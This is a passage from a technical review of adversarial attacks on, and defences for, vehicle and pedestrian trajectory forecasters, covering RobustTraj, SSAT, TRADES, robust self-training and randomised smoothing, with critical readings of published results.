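An attacker may want to turn left while the victim predicts that the attacker's car won't. If the attack alters only the car's past positions, the car may be unable to make the turn from the altered path, and the forecast would then be right. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore alter the past and future paths together. They perturb the car's controls, as AdvDO does, and can also require the future path to stay close to the original manoeuvre.

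They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, where the model used 1.2 seconds of history to forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The attack could move each past position by up to 0.9 metres. The error is averaged over 100 forecasts rather than taken from the best one.

| Attack on ADE | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, distance limit only | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
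| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with limits on the future path | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 49 m/s² is about five times that of gravity, so no car could follow those paths. The short time steps cause much of the problem. At ten positions per second, moving one position by 10 centimetres changes the apparent acceleration there by 20 m/s², compared with 0.8 m/s² at two positions per second. The simulator data also contain collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits that Zhang and colleagues' method derives from the data. The fall from 3.07 to 0.25 metres is therefore specific to this test, but it is a strong reason not to judge forecasters by attacks that use physically impossible paths.

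A car can be in danger even when the displacement error is small. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues also designed an attack in which the attacker steers towards a collision while the forecast stays the same as it was for the normal path. About 72% of the paths led to a collision that the model failed to predict, although the ADE, measured against the original path, was only about 0.12 metres. At that point the crash was at most 1.2 seconds away.

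### A benchmark of newer forecasters

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of attack, with limits on the future path, to newer models trained on recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives the models' best-of-6 ADE. An attack designed for ADAPT with a budget of 0.25 metres should do much less damage to another model than an attack designed for that model with a budget of 1 metre.

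| Model | No attack | Attack designed for ADAPT, 0.25 m | Attack designed for the model itself, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.21 m | 10.23 m |

ADAPT behaves as expected, but AutoBot and Wayformer fail equally badly under both attacks. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues conclude that attackers may not need to know which model a car uses. They may be right, but the attack procedure also smooths each path, and such uniform errors suggest that these two models may fail on any path smoothed this way. Testing them on smoothed paths without an attack would show whether smoothing is the cause. Until then, the rise in error to between seven and nine times its clean level is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

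Training data also mattered. Wayformer trained only on Argoverse 2 had a clean error of 3.21 metres on the roundabouts, more than twice its error when trained on roundabouts. Under attack, however, the Argoverse 2 version had the lower error, at 8.3 metres compared with 10.2. The more accurate model was again less robust, although neither version had adversarial training.

### Attacks on the data inside the car

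*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has already got past the car's perception system. Its models predict the test car's own path from 97 numbers, which describe the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. Three kinds of model had an average error below 0.08 metres without an attack at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Ten-step PGD raised the final error to 5.3–8.0 metres, and one-step FGSM raised it to 1.9–3.0 metres.

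The budget makes these figures hard to interpret. The attacker may change each number by 0.05 in its own unit, without scaling. That changes a distance in metres by only 5 centimetres, but a lane curvature of 0.05 per metre turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A forecaster that follows the lane should then predict a very different path. The study therefore shows that someone who can edit the car's internal data can mislead it badly, but it doesn't show that the models are unusually fragile.

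### Robot control

Forecasting error is only a proxy for how well the car drives, which is what matters. Research on robot learning has measured how much adversarial training reduces task performance. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that adversarially trained controllers make characteristic errors of their own, and that for the robot as a whole the harm outweighs the gain in robustness.

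Lechner, Amini and colleagues returned to the question in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), testing whether newer robust training methods had changed the answer for autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation, and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off slightly, but the harm to clean performance still outweighed the gain in robustness by about a factor of ten.

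Small losses in accuracy matter so much in control partly because a robot makes many decisions in a row. Suppose adversarial training raises the chance of a serious mistake at each step from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a run without any such mistake falls from 37% to 14%, even if nobody attacks the robot.

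## Trajectory forecasting: training methods that lower the cost

Plain adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 metres raised AgentFormer's clean ADE by 35%. RobustTraj, which Cao, Xu and colleagues developed to limit this increase, raised it by only 3% and made the model much more robust. It uses a different attack from plain adversarial training, adds a loss on clean histories, penalises changes in how the model encodes a history, and adds training paths generated by a simple model of how cars move.

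### An attack that doesn't depend on chance

AgentFormer and Social-GAN produce several forecasts from the same history by drawing a new random vector, called a latent code, for each one. An encoder summarises the history, and a decoder combines the summary with the code to produce a path.

The obvious attack draws new codes at every PGD step and changes the history to increase the error of the closest path, so its gradient depends on which codes it draws. If the closest path in one step ends a metre to the left of the true position, the attack pushes the forecast further left. In the next step, the closest path may end a metre to the right, so the attack pushes right and undoes its previous change. These reversals can weaken the attack so much that a model trained against it learns little.

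RobustTraj's attack always uses the average code. Let X be the history, Y the recorded future, g the forecaster and z̄ the mean of the code's distribution for the altered history. The attack looks for

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ g(X + δ, z̄) − Y ‖²

Fixing the code keeps the PGD steps from canceling out by chance. Averaging the gradient over many random codes would also help, but it takes many passes through the network per step. With the fixed code, two PGD steps during training worked about as well as longer attacks.

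### Keeping the forecast tied to the history

Training on attacked histories can make a forecaster of this kind ignore the history. Cao, Xu and colleagues showed this on MNIST by training a network to draw three quarters of a digit from the top-left quarter and a random code. The network drew digits that matched the quarter when it was trained on clean quarters, but after training on attacked ones it drew the same digit for a given code, whatever the quarter showed. Random black and white specks had a similar but weaker effect. A forecaster with this fault would predict common paths, such as driving straight on, regardless of what the car had just done.

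RobustTraj therefore adds two terms to the loss:

L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + β · ‖ f(X + δ) − f(X) ‖

L is the model's usual training loss and f(X) is the encoded history. The first term is plain adversarial training. The second trains the model on clean histories. The third, with β = 0.1, penalizes large changes in f(X) caused by small changes in the history.

The last addition is more training data, made up of ordinary paths generated with the kinematic bicycle model that AdvDO uses to build attacks. For each car, the method picks a direction (forward, backward, left or right) and adjusts the acceleration and the rate of change of curvature to shift the path that way. A penalty keeps the car away from others, and a limit on the shift keeps it in its lane.

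### What each part contributes

Cao, Xu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to mini-AgentFormer, a smaller version of AgentFormer without the map. Each cell gives the ADE in metres for budgets of 0.5 and 1 metre.

| Training | Clean ADE | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.05 / 2.05 | 6.86 / 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 / 2.78 | 5.44 / 9.20 |
| Fixed-code attack | 2.61 / 2.55 | 3.88 / 4.35 |
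| Fixed-code attack and penalty | 2.29 / 2.31 | 3.76 / 4.28 |
| The same with the clean loss | 2.23 / 2.19 | 3.71 / 3.83 |
| The same with extra paths (RobustTraj) | 2.14 / 2.11 | 3.69 / 3.82 |

The fixed-code attack accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement over plain adversarial training when the models are attacked. The other three parts account for most of the recovery in clean error, and the penalty seems to matter most. So part of the damage that plain adversarial training did to these models came from a badly designed attack, and that part is little evidence of a necessary conflict between accuracy and robustness.

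How much the penalty contributes is uncertain, because clean error first falls and then rises as its weight increases. With the 0.5-metre budget, clean ADE was 2.61 metres without the penalty and 2.19 with a weight of only 0.01. It rose again at larger weights, to 2.29 at 0.1 and 2.57 at 10. The error under attack hardly changed at weights of 0.1 and above. Distances between encoded histories may be so large that even a tiny weight matters, but the drop from 2.61 to 2.19 could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

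### How robust are the resulting models?

The next table compares normal training with RobustTraj for a budget of 0.5 metres. The main attack limits only how far each position moves. The restricted attack, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, also limits speed and acceleration.

| Model | Clean ADE | ADE, main attack | ADE, restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 1.86 → 1.91 m | 5.09 → 2.73 m | 2.62 → 2.14 m |
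| Mini-AgentFormer | 2.05 → 2.14 m | 6.86 → 3.69 m | 3.24 → 2.50 m |
| Social-GAN | 4.80 → 4.95 m | 10.52 → 5.20 m | 6.45 → 5.01 m |

The last column matters most because plain adversarial training had worsened these models under the restricted attack in five of six comparisons, while RobustTraj improved them in all six. If every metre of error counts equally, RobustTraj lowers AgentFormer's average error once attackers alter about 2% of paths with the main attack, or 9% with the restricted one. For plain adversarial training, the threshold under the main attack was 34%.

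AgentFormer's other measures show the same pattern. With a 1-metre budget, its miss rate on clean data rose only from 29% to 31%. Under attack, its miss rate fell from 88% to 51% and its off-road rate from 30% to 7%.

Doubling the attack budget to 1 metre raised the normal AgentFormer's error under attack from 5.09 to 8.57 metres, but RobustTraj's only from 2.73 to 2.86. The two RobustTraj figures come from separate models, each trained for its own budget, so the small increase isn't quite the warning sign of misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe. The result is still surprisingly good, though, and calls for a stronger test.

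With a budget of 1 metre, as in the earlier constant-speed example, an attacker can make a car look exactly like one driving 1.33 m/s faster or slower. The two cars' future paths are 5.3 metres apart on average. A model that makes a single forecast must predict the same path for both, so its clean error for one car and its attacked error for the other add up to at least 5.3 metres. RobustTraj's average clean and attacked errors add up to only 4.8 metres with the same budget.

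Best-of-5 scoring probably explains part of this, because a model can spread its five forecasts over several speeds and only the best one counts. Spreading them is a sensible response to an uncertain history, but it protects a car only if its planner considers all five. The test attack may also be too weak, since it is the same kind used in training. Testing with a gradient-free attack would help show whether it is.

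### The planner test

Cao, Xu and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples candidate paths and repeatedly optimises the self-driving car's controls. The attacker altered another car's path by up to 1 metre over a series of frames. With the normally trained forecaster, the self-driving car collided in 10 cases. With RobustTraj, it avoided all 10 collisions. An earlier defence based on data augmentation and smoothed training paths failed to prevent at least one.

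This is the most relevant result in the paper because it measures crashes rather than forecast error in metres, but it rests on only 10 cases. A robust model that still crashed in a quarter of such cases would avoid all 10 crashes about 6% of the time. The test also used only cases in which the normal model had failed, so it can't reveal crashes that only the robust model would cause. As in the AdvDO test, the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react.

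### SSAT: labels for headway and direction

Jiao and colleagues see the lack of class labels as the main difficulty. Without them, they argue, attacks on trajectories follow less regular patterns and robust models are harder to train. Their method, semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT), supplies labels for two things that a person could read from a car's movement:

- **Headway** is the time between the car in front passing a point and this car passing it.
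- **Direction** has three classes: straight on, left and right. The last two include lane changes.

SSAT places an autoencoder after LaneGCN's feature extractor. The encoder compresses the features into one number for headway, three for direction and a set of unnamed features, and the decoder turns these into a path.

Labels exist only for some scenes, since headway requires a car in front and many drivers' intentions are unclear. For the other scenes, SSAT only requires the encoder's values to have a realistic overall distribution. For headway, this is a log-normal curve that Jiao and colleagues fitted to Argoverse 1, with a median of about 1.07 seconds. Small networks called discriminators learn to tell the encoder's values from random draws from that distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This training is also called "adversarial", but it does not attack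 the input.

During adversarial training, SSAT penalises errors in the two labels as well as in the path. Suppose a car drives straight on with a headway of 1.5 seconds, and an attack makes the encoder assign "straight" a probability of 0.3 and predict a headway of 1.1 seconds. The extra loss is −ln 0.3 + (1.5 − 1.1)² = 1.20 + 0.16 = 1.36. SSAT gives this loss more weight if the attack has changed the most likely direction, so the model learns to predict the manoeuvre correctly before it refines the path.

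The Mixup-SSAT variant mixes attacked and clean scenes in training to recover some clean accuracy. The table shows ADE in metres on clean scenes and under attacks with a budget of 1 metre.

| Training | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 / 5.17 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.78 / 3.93 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.87 / 3.68 |
| SSAT | 1.75 / 3.51 | 1.20 / 2.67 | 1.87 / 2.90 |
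| Mixup-SSAT | 1.64 / 3.73 | 1.07 / 3.33 | 1.86 / 3.17 |

SSAT is the most robust method on all three datasets, but it doesn't reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On Argoverse 2 it raised clean ADE by 52%, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres, compared with 34% for plain adversarial training. Some of this rise comes from the autoencoder. Jiao and colleagues found that it was slightly less accurate on clean data even before adversarial training, because it compresses the features.

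SSAT helped most against attacks along the direction of travel. On ApolloScape, such an attack caused an error of 3.42 metres in the normal model, 3.05 metres after plain adversarial training and 1.26 metres after SSAT. Jiao and colleagues report error reductions of 32% to 73%, but the fall from 3.93 to 2.90 metres on ApolloScape is 26%.

The labels seem to account for about half of SSAT's gain over plain adversarial training in the main test. For models trained and tested on attacks that maximise ADE on Argoverse 1, the error was 3.76 metres with plain adversarial training, 3.48 with SSAT's architecture but no labels, and 3.24 with the labels. SSAT also transferred better to unfamiliar attacks. Under attacks along the direction of travel, the same models had errors of 2.66 metres after plain adversarial training and 1.45 after SSAT. Without adversarial training, the architecture made almost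 no difference, with an error under attack of 5.16 metres compared with 5.17 for ordinary LaneGCN.

### How much clean accuracy does mixing recover?

On Argoverse 2, mixing in clean scenes recovered 0.13 of the 0.41 metres of accuracy that SSAT had lost on clean data, but lost 0.66 of the 1.85 metres that SSAT had gained under attack. Both are about a third, so mixing shifted the balance between accuracy and robustness without clearly improving the trade-off.

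Mixup-SSAT improves on plain adversarial training. Its clean error is almost identical on every dataset, and its error under attack is lower by 2% on Argoverse 1, 9% on Argoverse 2 and 14% on ApolloScape. A fairer comparison would add the clean scenes that Mixup-SSAT uses to plain adversarial training, which might lower its clean error.

In RobustTraj, the loss on clean scenes made a similarly modest difference, lowering mini-AgentFormer's clean ADE by 0.06 metres with the smaller budget and 0.12 metres with the larger. It is unclear why RobustTraj ends up so much closer to normal accuracy than Mixup-SSAT. The two studies used different forecasters and data, and RobustTraj's score counts only the best of five forecasts. RobustTraj also penalises any change in the encoded history, while SSAT's extra loss covers only headway and direction. Adding RobustTraj's penalty to LaneGCN would show whether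 the penalty explains the gap.

### Can TRADES be applied to trajectories?

Jiao and colleagues write that few of the methods for balancing accuracy and robustness, which include TRADES and robust self-training, can be applied to trajectory forecasting, because it has no class labels and because regression is more sensitive to errors in augmented data. They say in their introduction that their experiments show TRADES and data augmentation are either inapplicable or ineffective, but their results include two kinds of augmentation and no version of TRADES.

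The TRADES penalty can be applied to trajectory forecasting, which has no class labels, because it needs no labels and can use a distance in metres instead of the KL divergence.

Like TRADES, RobustTraj combines a loss on clean inputs with a penalty on changes under attack. Cao, Xu and colleagues also trained mini-AgentFormer against an attack that changes the encoded history as much as possible, without using the recorded future. TRADES chooses its attacks in the same way, but maximises the change in the final output instead. With a budget of 0.5 metres, training against the encoded-history attack gave a clean ADE of 2.47 metres and an attacked ADE of 3.94, close to the 2.61 and 3.88 from the fixed-code attack. Training against attacks in the style of TRADES therefore works for at least one forecaster.

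RobustTraj still differs from TRADES in that it also trains the model to predict the recorded future from the attacked history. Its penalty also applies to the encoding rather than the forecasts, so a model can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. For example, if the encoder divides all its values by ten and the decoder multiplies them by ten, the forecasts stay the same but the penalty falls by 90%. Penalizing changes in the forecasts themselves, in metres, would prevent this.

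The harder problem is choosing a distance between two *sets* of forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that a car will go straight on with probability 0.9 or turn left with probability 0.1, and the two paths end 15 metres apart. Two attacks show what can go wrong:

- The first attack only swaps the order in which the model lists the paths. A penalty that compares first with first and second with second records a change of 15 metres, although the forecast is the same.
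- The second attack leaves both paths in place but swaps their probabilities. The same penalty records no change, although a planner would now expect a left turn.

A suitable distance would match each path to its nearest counterpart and account for the paths' probabilities. For a model that makes a single forecast, the ordinary distance between the two paths is enough. TRADES is applicable, but neither research group tested TRADES itself, so how well it would work is unknown.

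Jiao and colleagues' other reason has more support. One of their augmentation methods generated new histories by adding noise to the model's internal features. It raised clean ADE on Argoverse 2 from 0.79 to 1.99 metres and hardly improved robustness. If each new history kept the future of the original, many of the pairs would have been wrong. Adding drivable paths in RobustTraj slightly lowered clean error, so the quality of the added data seems to matter more than whether the task is regression.

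### What robust self-training would need

Robust self-training for images needs a normal classifier to label the new images. Trajectory forecasting doesn't need this step, because the last six seconds of a recorded track serve as the label for the part before them. Once software has located the cars in new driving recordings, those recordings can be used as labelled data.

In *PPT*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) used this to pretrain ordinary forecasters. They ran existing object detectors and a simple tracker over sensor recordings, which gave 8.6 million tracks, typically within half a metre of the human-checked ones. They pretrained a forecaster called MTR on these tracks, then fine-tuned it on the checked data. On nuScenes, pretraining lowered its best-of-6 ADE from 0.472 to 0.325 metres with a tenth of the checked data and from 0.327 to 0.298 with all of it. These are gains in clean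 accuracy. Extra images reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training on such tracks would be a natural next experiment.

When nobody actually drove a history, it has no recorded future, so a forecaster's own predictions become useful as labels. A version of robust self-training for trajectories could train on these labels. This is an extrapolation from the image method, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

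1. Train a normal forecaster on recorded scenes.
2. Invent new histories by changing the controls in a bicycle model, without trying to fool the forecaster.
3. Label each invented history with the normal forecaster's predictions, including their probabilities.
4. Train a new forecaster adversarially on the recorded and invented scenes together.

The labels must come before the attack, because the normal forecaster is only reliable on histories that nobody has designed to mislead it.

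This could reduce the problem of fixed targets. Suppose an invented history drifts left at 0.3 m/s, while the recorded car drove straight on. Training on the recorded future would teach the model to ignore the drift. A normal forecaster might predict that the car will be 1.8 metres further left after six seconds, which is the better answer if the drift is real.

Predicted labels would also be less random than recorded ones. If 70% of cars with a certain history go straight on and 30% turn, each recording shows only one outcome, while a good forecaster gives both. But forecasts are often wrong by a metre or more, whereas the classifier that labelled the extra CIFAR-10 images was 96% accurate on clean test images, so some filtering would probably be necessary. *Semi-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction with Pseudo Label Regeneration and BEVMix* (2023) does this for a related task, predicting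 how each cell of a map-like grid will move. It checks a trained model's labels against the next recorded frame and replaces unreliable ones with an average of their reliable neighbours. Invented histories have no next frame, so they would need a different check.

### A test with random noise

The nearest existing experiment uses random errors instead of attacks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) trained pedestrian forecasters on histories with slowly drifting noise, like the errors of real tracking software. A teacher model, trained on clean histories and then frozen, received the clean version of each history. The student model received the noisy version and learned to predict both the true future and the teacher's forecast.

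Adding the teacher lowered the best-of-20 ADE by 7% to 22% compared with noisy training alone, in all nine combinations of dataset and forecaster. The true future was already available in every case, so the teacher's forecast must have added something useful beyond that, perhaps because it is less random than a single recorded path.

The student's error depended heavily on how it copied the teacher. The table gives the ADE in metres on VIRAT, a dataset of surveillance video.

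| Forecaster | Noise alone | Teacher, copying position and uncertainty | Teacher, copying position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| VISTA | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SingularTrajectory | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Training the student to copy the teacher's uncertainty with a KL divergence removed the whole benefit. Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that the teacher has a clean history and can be more certain than the student should be. TRADES may have the same problem. Its KL penalty would push a forecaster to be as confident about an attacked history as about a clean one, so a penalty on predicted positions alone may work better.

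These results are encouraging for robust self-training, but they don't test its main expected benefit. The noise is random, which is much easier to resist than an attack. The comparison uses only imperfect histories, so it doesn't show whether the teacher protects clean accuracy. The teacher also labels real histories rather than invented ones.

### Later defences

Few papers on newer methods report both clean and attacked errors for adversarially trained forecasters. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) found 17 papers on measuring or improving robustness. Accuracy on clean data tended to fall after training on altered histories, and mixing in clean scenes could help. None of the papers tried to make an already trained forecaster more robust, for example by pruning, which removes some of its weights. *Adversarial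 Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) still lists RobustTraj and SSAT as the main forms of adversarial training for trajectories, along with a defence based on causal inference.

Some of the newer work changes the forecaster's design instead of its training. *Curb Your Attention* presents CRiTIC, a transformer that estimates which road users influence one another and filters out information from the rest. The paper tests it by altering road users who have no influence on the predicted car. This is a much narrower threat than an attacker who alters the path that the model must continue, because the model needs that path and cannot filter it out. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, likewise describe work on countermeasures as limited. They report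 that randomised smoothing made several forecasters more robust without reducing their clean accuracy.

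## Randomised smoothing: guaranteed bounds on forecasts and their price

The robustness figures for RobustTraj and SSAT come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more damage. Randomised smoothing gives a bound on the forecast that holds for every attack within the budget. It runs the forecaster on many noisy copies of the input and reports the median or mean of the results, so it needs no access to the forecaster's weights.

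*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applied randomised smoothing to forecasts of pedestrians' paths. On part of the data, a PGD attack raised the FDE of the EqMotion forecaster from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The smoothed version has a guaranteed worst-case FDE of 1.87 metres under the same attack budget. The 1.73 metres is a lower bound on the original model's worst-case error, since a stronger attack might raise it further, whereas the 1.87 metres is an upper bound on the smoothed model's, so these figures don't establish which model is more robust. Only the upper bound, however, could support a safety argument.

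The guarantee limits how far an attack can move the forecast, so a forecast that was wrong to begin with may stay wrong.

### Bounds on the median

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced median smoothing for models that output numbers. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and repeat this many times.
2. Run the forecaster on each noisy copy and sort the outputs.
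3. Report the median as the forecast.
4. Read off the outputs at percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No attack of ℓ2 size up to R can move the median outside this interval.

The last step uses the fact that if an event has probability p under Gaussian noise, moving the centre of the noise by R cannot lower that probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). For example, if R = σ and 84.1% of the noisy forecasts are below 3 metres, then Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1, and at least Φ(1 − 1) = 50% of them are still below 3 metres after an attack, so the median is too. The same argument gives the lower limit.

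Suppose a forecaster multiplies a pedestrian's sideways speed by six to predict the sideways distance after six seconds, but a fault makes it predict 20 metres for any speed between 0.35 and 0.40 m/s. At a true speed of 0.3 m/s it correctly predicts 1.8 metres, but an attacker who can shift the speed by up to R = 0.1 m/s can make it predict 20. The smoothed forecast at 0.3 m/s is still 1.8 metres, because the fault changes only outputs that were already above the median.

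| σ | Percentiles | Guaranteed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% and 97.7% | 1.2 to 20 m |
| 0.1 | 15.9% and 84.1% | 1.2 to 3.2 m |
| 0.2 | 30.9% and 69.1% | 1.2 to 2.7 m |
| 0.4 | 40.1% and 59.9% | 1.2 to 2.7 m |

With too little noise, the upper percentile falls among the faulty outputs and the guarantee is useless. More noise narrows the interval, but never below 1.2 to 2.4 metres, which is what an attacker could achieve without the fault. Smoothing leaves a linear model unchanged, so it would not protect the constant-speed car forecaster whose prediction an attacker could shift by 9 metres.

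### How noise blunts a forecast

Smoothing affects a real pattern in the same way as a fault of the same width. Suppose that people who drift at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s are about to cross the street and will end up 8 metres away, and that the forecaster has learned this. At a speed of 0.3 m/s and σ = 0.1, 68% of the noisy copies stay in that range, so the median of their forecasts is the correct 8 metres. With σ = 0.2, only 38% stay in the range, and the smoothed forecast drops to 3.2 metres.

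Bahari and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the smoothed forecaster predicts the same values whatever the input. Its bounds are then as tight as possible, but its forecasts are useless.

### Why the mean does worse

The mean is more sensitive to outliers. In the example with the fault and σ = 0.1, 15% of the noisy copies produce 20 metres, which pulls the mean up to 4.5 metres before anyone attacks. The usual guarantee for the mean also requires a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the model's outputs:

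l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) ± R/σ ), where q = (mean − l)/(u − l)

If outputs can range from −20 to 20 metres, the guaranteed interval is −10.5 to 16.0 metres, compared with 1.2 to 3.2 metres for the median.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a bound that doesn't require the model's outputs to be limited to a fixed range. If the noisy outputs have variance C, an attack can shift their mean by at most √C · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1). In the example, this bound is 8.6 metres, or 7.7 metres with a refinement that also uses the slope of the smoothed model. The largest shift an attacker could actually cause is about 2.5 metres. The bound is looser because it must hold for every model with the same variance and slope.

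### Guaranteed bounds for pedestrians

Bahari and colleagues tested both versions on Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines the ETH, UCY and WildTrack recordings of crowds. Each forecaster took nine past positions as input and predicted the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. The budget was R = 0.1 metres for the whole history, or about 3 centimetres per position if spread evenly. For the mean, they clamped each predicted coordinate to the range found in the training data. The median still gave much narrower bounds, so they used it for the remaining tests.

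At the lowest noise level tested, σ = 0.08, smoothing raised clean FDE by 1% to 6%, depending on the forecaster. More noise narrowed the bounds and increased the error. The table shows this for EqMotion, whose FDE without smoothing is 1.12 metres. The half-width in the table is half the diagonal of the guaranteed box around the final position.

| Clean FDE | Half-width without denoiser | Half-width with denoiser |
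|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.3 m | 0.96 m | 0.65 m |
| 1.4 m | 0.80 m | 0.57 m |

A σ of 0.28 gives a half-width of 0.72 metres and, by interpolation, an FDE of about 1.25 metres, 11% above the original.

The denoiser is a small diffusion model that removes noise from each copy before the forecaster sees it. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the denoiser and forecaster together. In the first version of the paper, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method, and reported exactly the same half-widths, so it is unclear how much the diffusion model contributes.

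These bounds are too wide to be useful in a crowd. Another pedestrian was inside smoothed EqMotion's guaranteed region in 57% of examples, although the predicted path itself led to a collision in only 10.6%. When the attacker could alter everyone's history instead of one person's, the bounds' half-width grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same clean error.

The bounds are also estimates, because Bahari and colleagues read the percentiles off 100 samples. With σ = 0.08, the upper limit is the 89.4th percentile, or roughly the 89th of the sorted outputs. To be 95% sure of not underestimating that percentile, they would have to use the 95th output. Chiang and colleagues make this correction and use 2,000 samples per image. Their smoothed object detector lost much more accuracy, with average precision falling from 48.7% to about 32%.

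### TrajRS: is the forecast close enough?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, replace the interval with a yes-or-no question: is the forecast within a safety distance s of the true path? If a share p of the noisy forecasts pass, then more than half would still pass under any attack smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if 97.7% pass and σ is 0.4 metres, the certified radius is 0.8 metres. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite sample.

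Many forecasters output several paths, so robustness can be defined in two ways. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires only the best of k paths to be within s. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires every path to be within s, although the algorithm accepts a noisy input if there is sufficient confidence that at least 99% of that input's paths are.

The table shows clean best-of-20 ADE in metres on 500 samples from ETH and UCY.

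| Noise | Trajectron++ | MID | AgentFormer | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| σ = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Smoothing nearly tripled MemoNet's error but lowered that of Trajectron++ and MID at every noise level. The improvements probably come from clustering rather than the noise, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The smoothed version collects paths from 10,000 noisy copies of the input, groups them into 20 clusters and is scored on the best cluster centre. Clustering many paths from the unsmoothed model would be a fairer baseline.

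For the stricter question, they report radii for one pedestrian from the ETH and UCY data, with σ = 0.3 and 1,000 noisy copies. Trajectron++ and MID had a radius of 0.73 metres at every safety distance from 2 to 5 metres. That is the largest radius this sample size can certify, so the result doesn't show which of the two is more robust. AgentFormer could not be certified at a safety distance of 2 metres, and its radius rose from 0.25 metres at a safety distance of 3 metres to 0.70 metres at 5. A forecaster that deliberately lists very different paths will often fail this test, because some of those paths must be far from the true one.

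For the best-of-20 question, the smoothed models' certified safety rate stayed above the original models' rate under PGD, up to the largest radius the method could certify. This is better evidence of a real gain than Bahari and colleagues' comparison, although the two rates measure slightly different things. The certificate guarantees that most noisy forecasts pass, but the path finally reported may still fail. Computing the certificate also requires knowing the true future, so it can be used to evaluate a forecaster but not to warn a car while it is moving.

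### When the median future is one that nobody would choose

If a car may either turn now or wait, averaging the two forecasts can produce a path that stops in the middle of the junction. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping the noisy forecasts first and smoothing within each group, which keeps each possible manoeuvre and its probability.

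Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on 200 left-turn situations from a driving simulator. The self-driving car went ahead if the forecast probability that the other driver would wait was above 95%. Both cars went in 7.5% of cases with ordinary mean smoothing, in 16.5% when the method discarded outliers before averaging, and in 2.5% with clustering. Discarding outliers probably did worst because it removes the less likely manoeuvre. They don't report how often the self-driving car went ahead, so some of the improvement may come from it waiting more often. The guarantee can also get weaker with each group that clustering adds.

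### Smoothing and adversarial training on the same data

Liu and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of the two defences, because they tested both on the same forecaster, DeepVAR, with the same attacks. Their smoothed model is also trained on noisy inputs, so the table includes results for noisy training without smoothing. Each cell gives the weighted quantile loss on clean data and under the deterministic attack on all the series it may alter.

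| Dataset | Noisy training only | Noisy training and smoothing | Mini-max adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.157 / 0.406 | 0.153 / 0.424 | 0.184 / 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0.229 / 0.841 | 0.218 / 0.833 | 0.215 / 0.750 |
| Taxi | 1.214 / 2.553 | 1.257 / 2.542 | 1.045 / 2.237 |
| Wiki | 0.087 / 0.436 | 0.080 / 0.445 | 0.233 / 0.219 |

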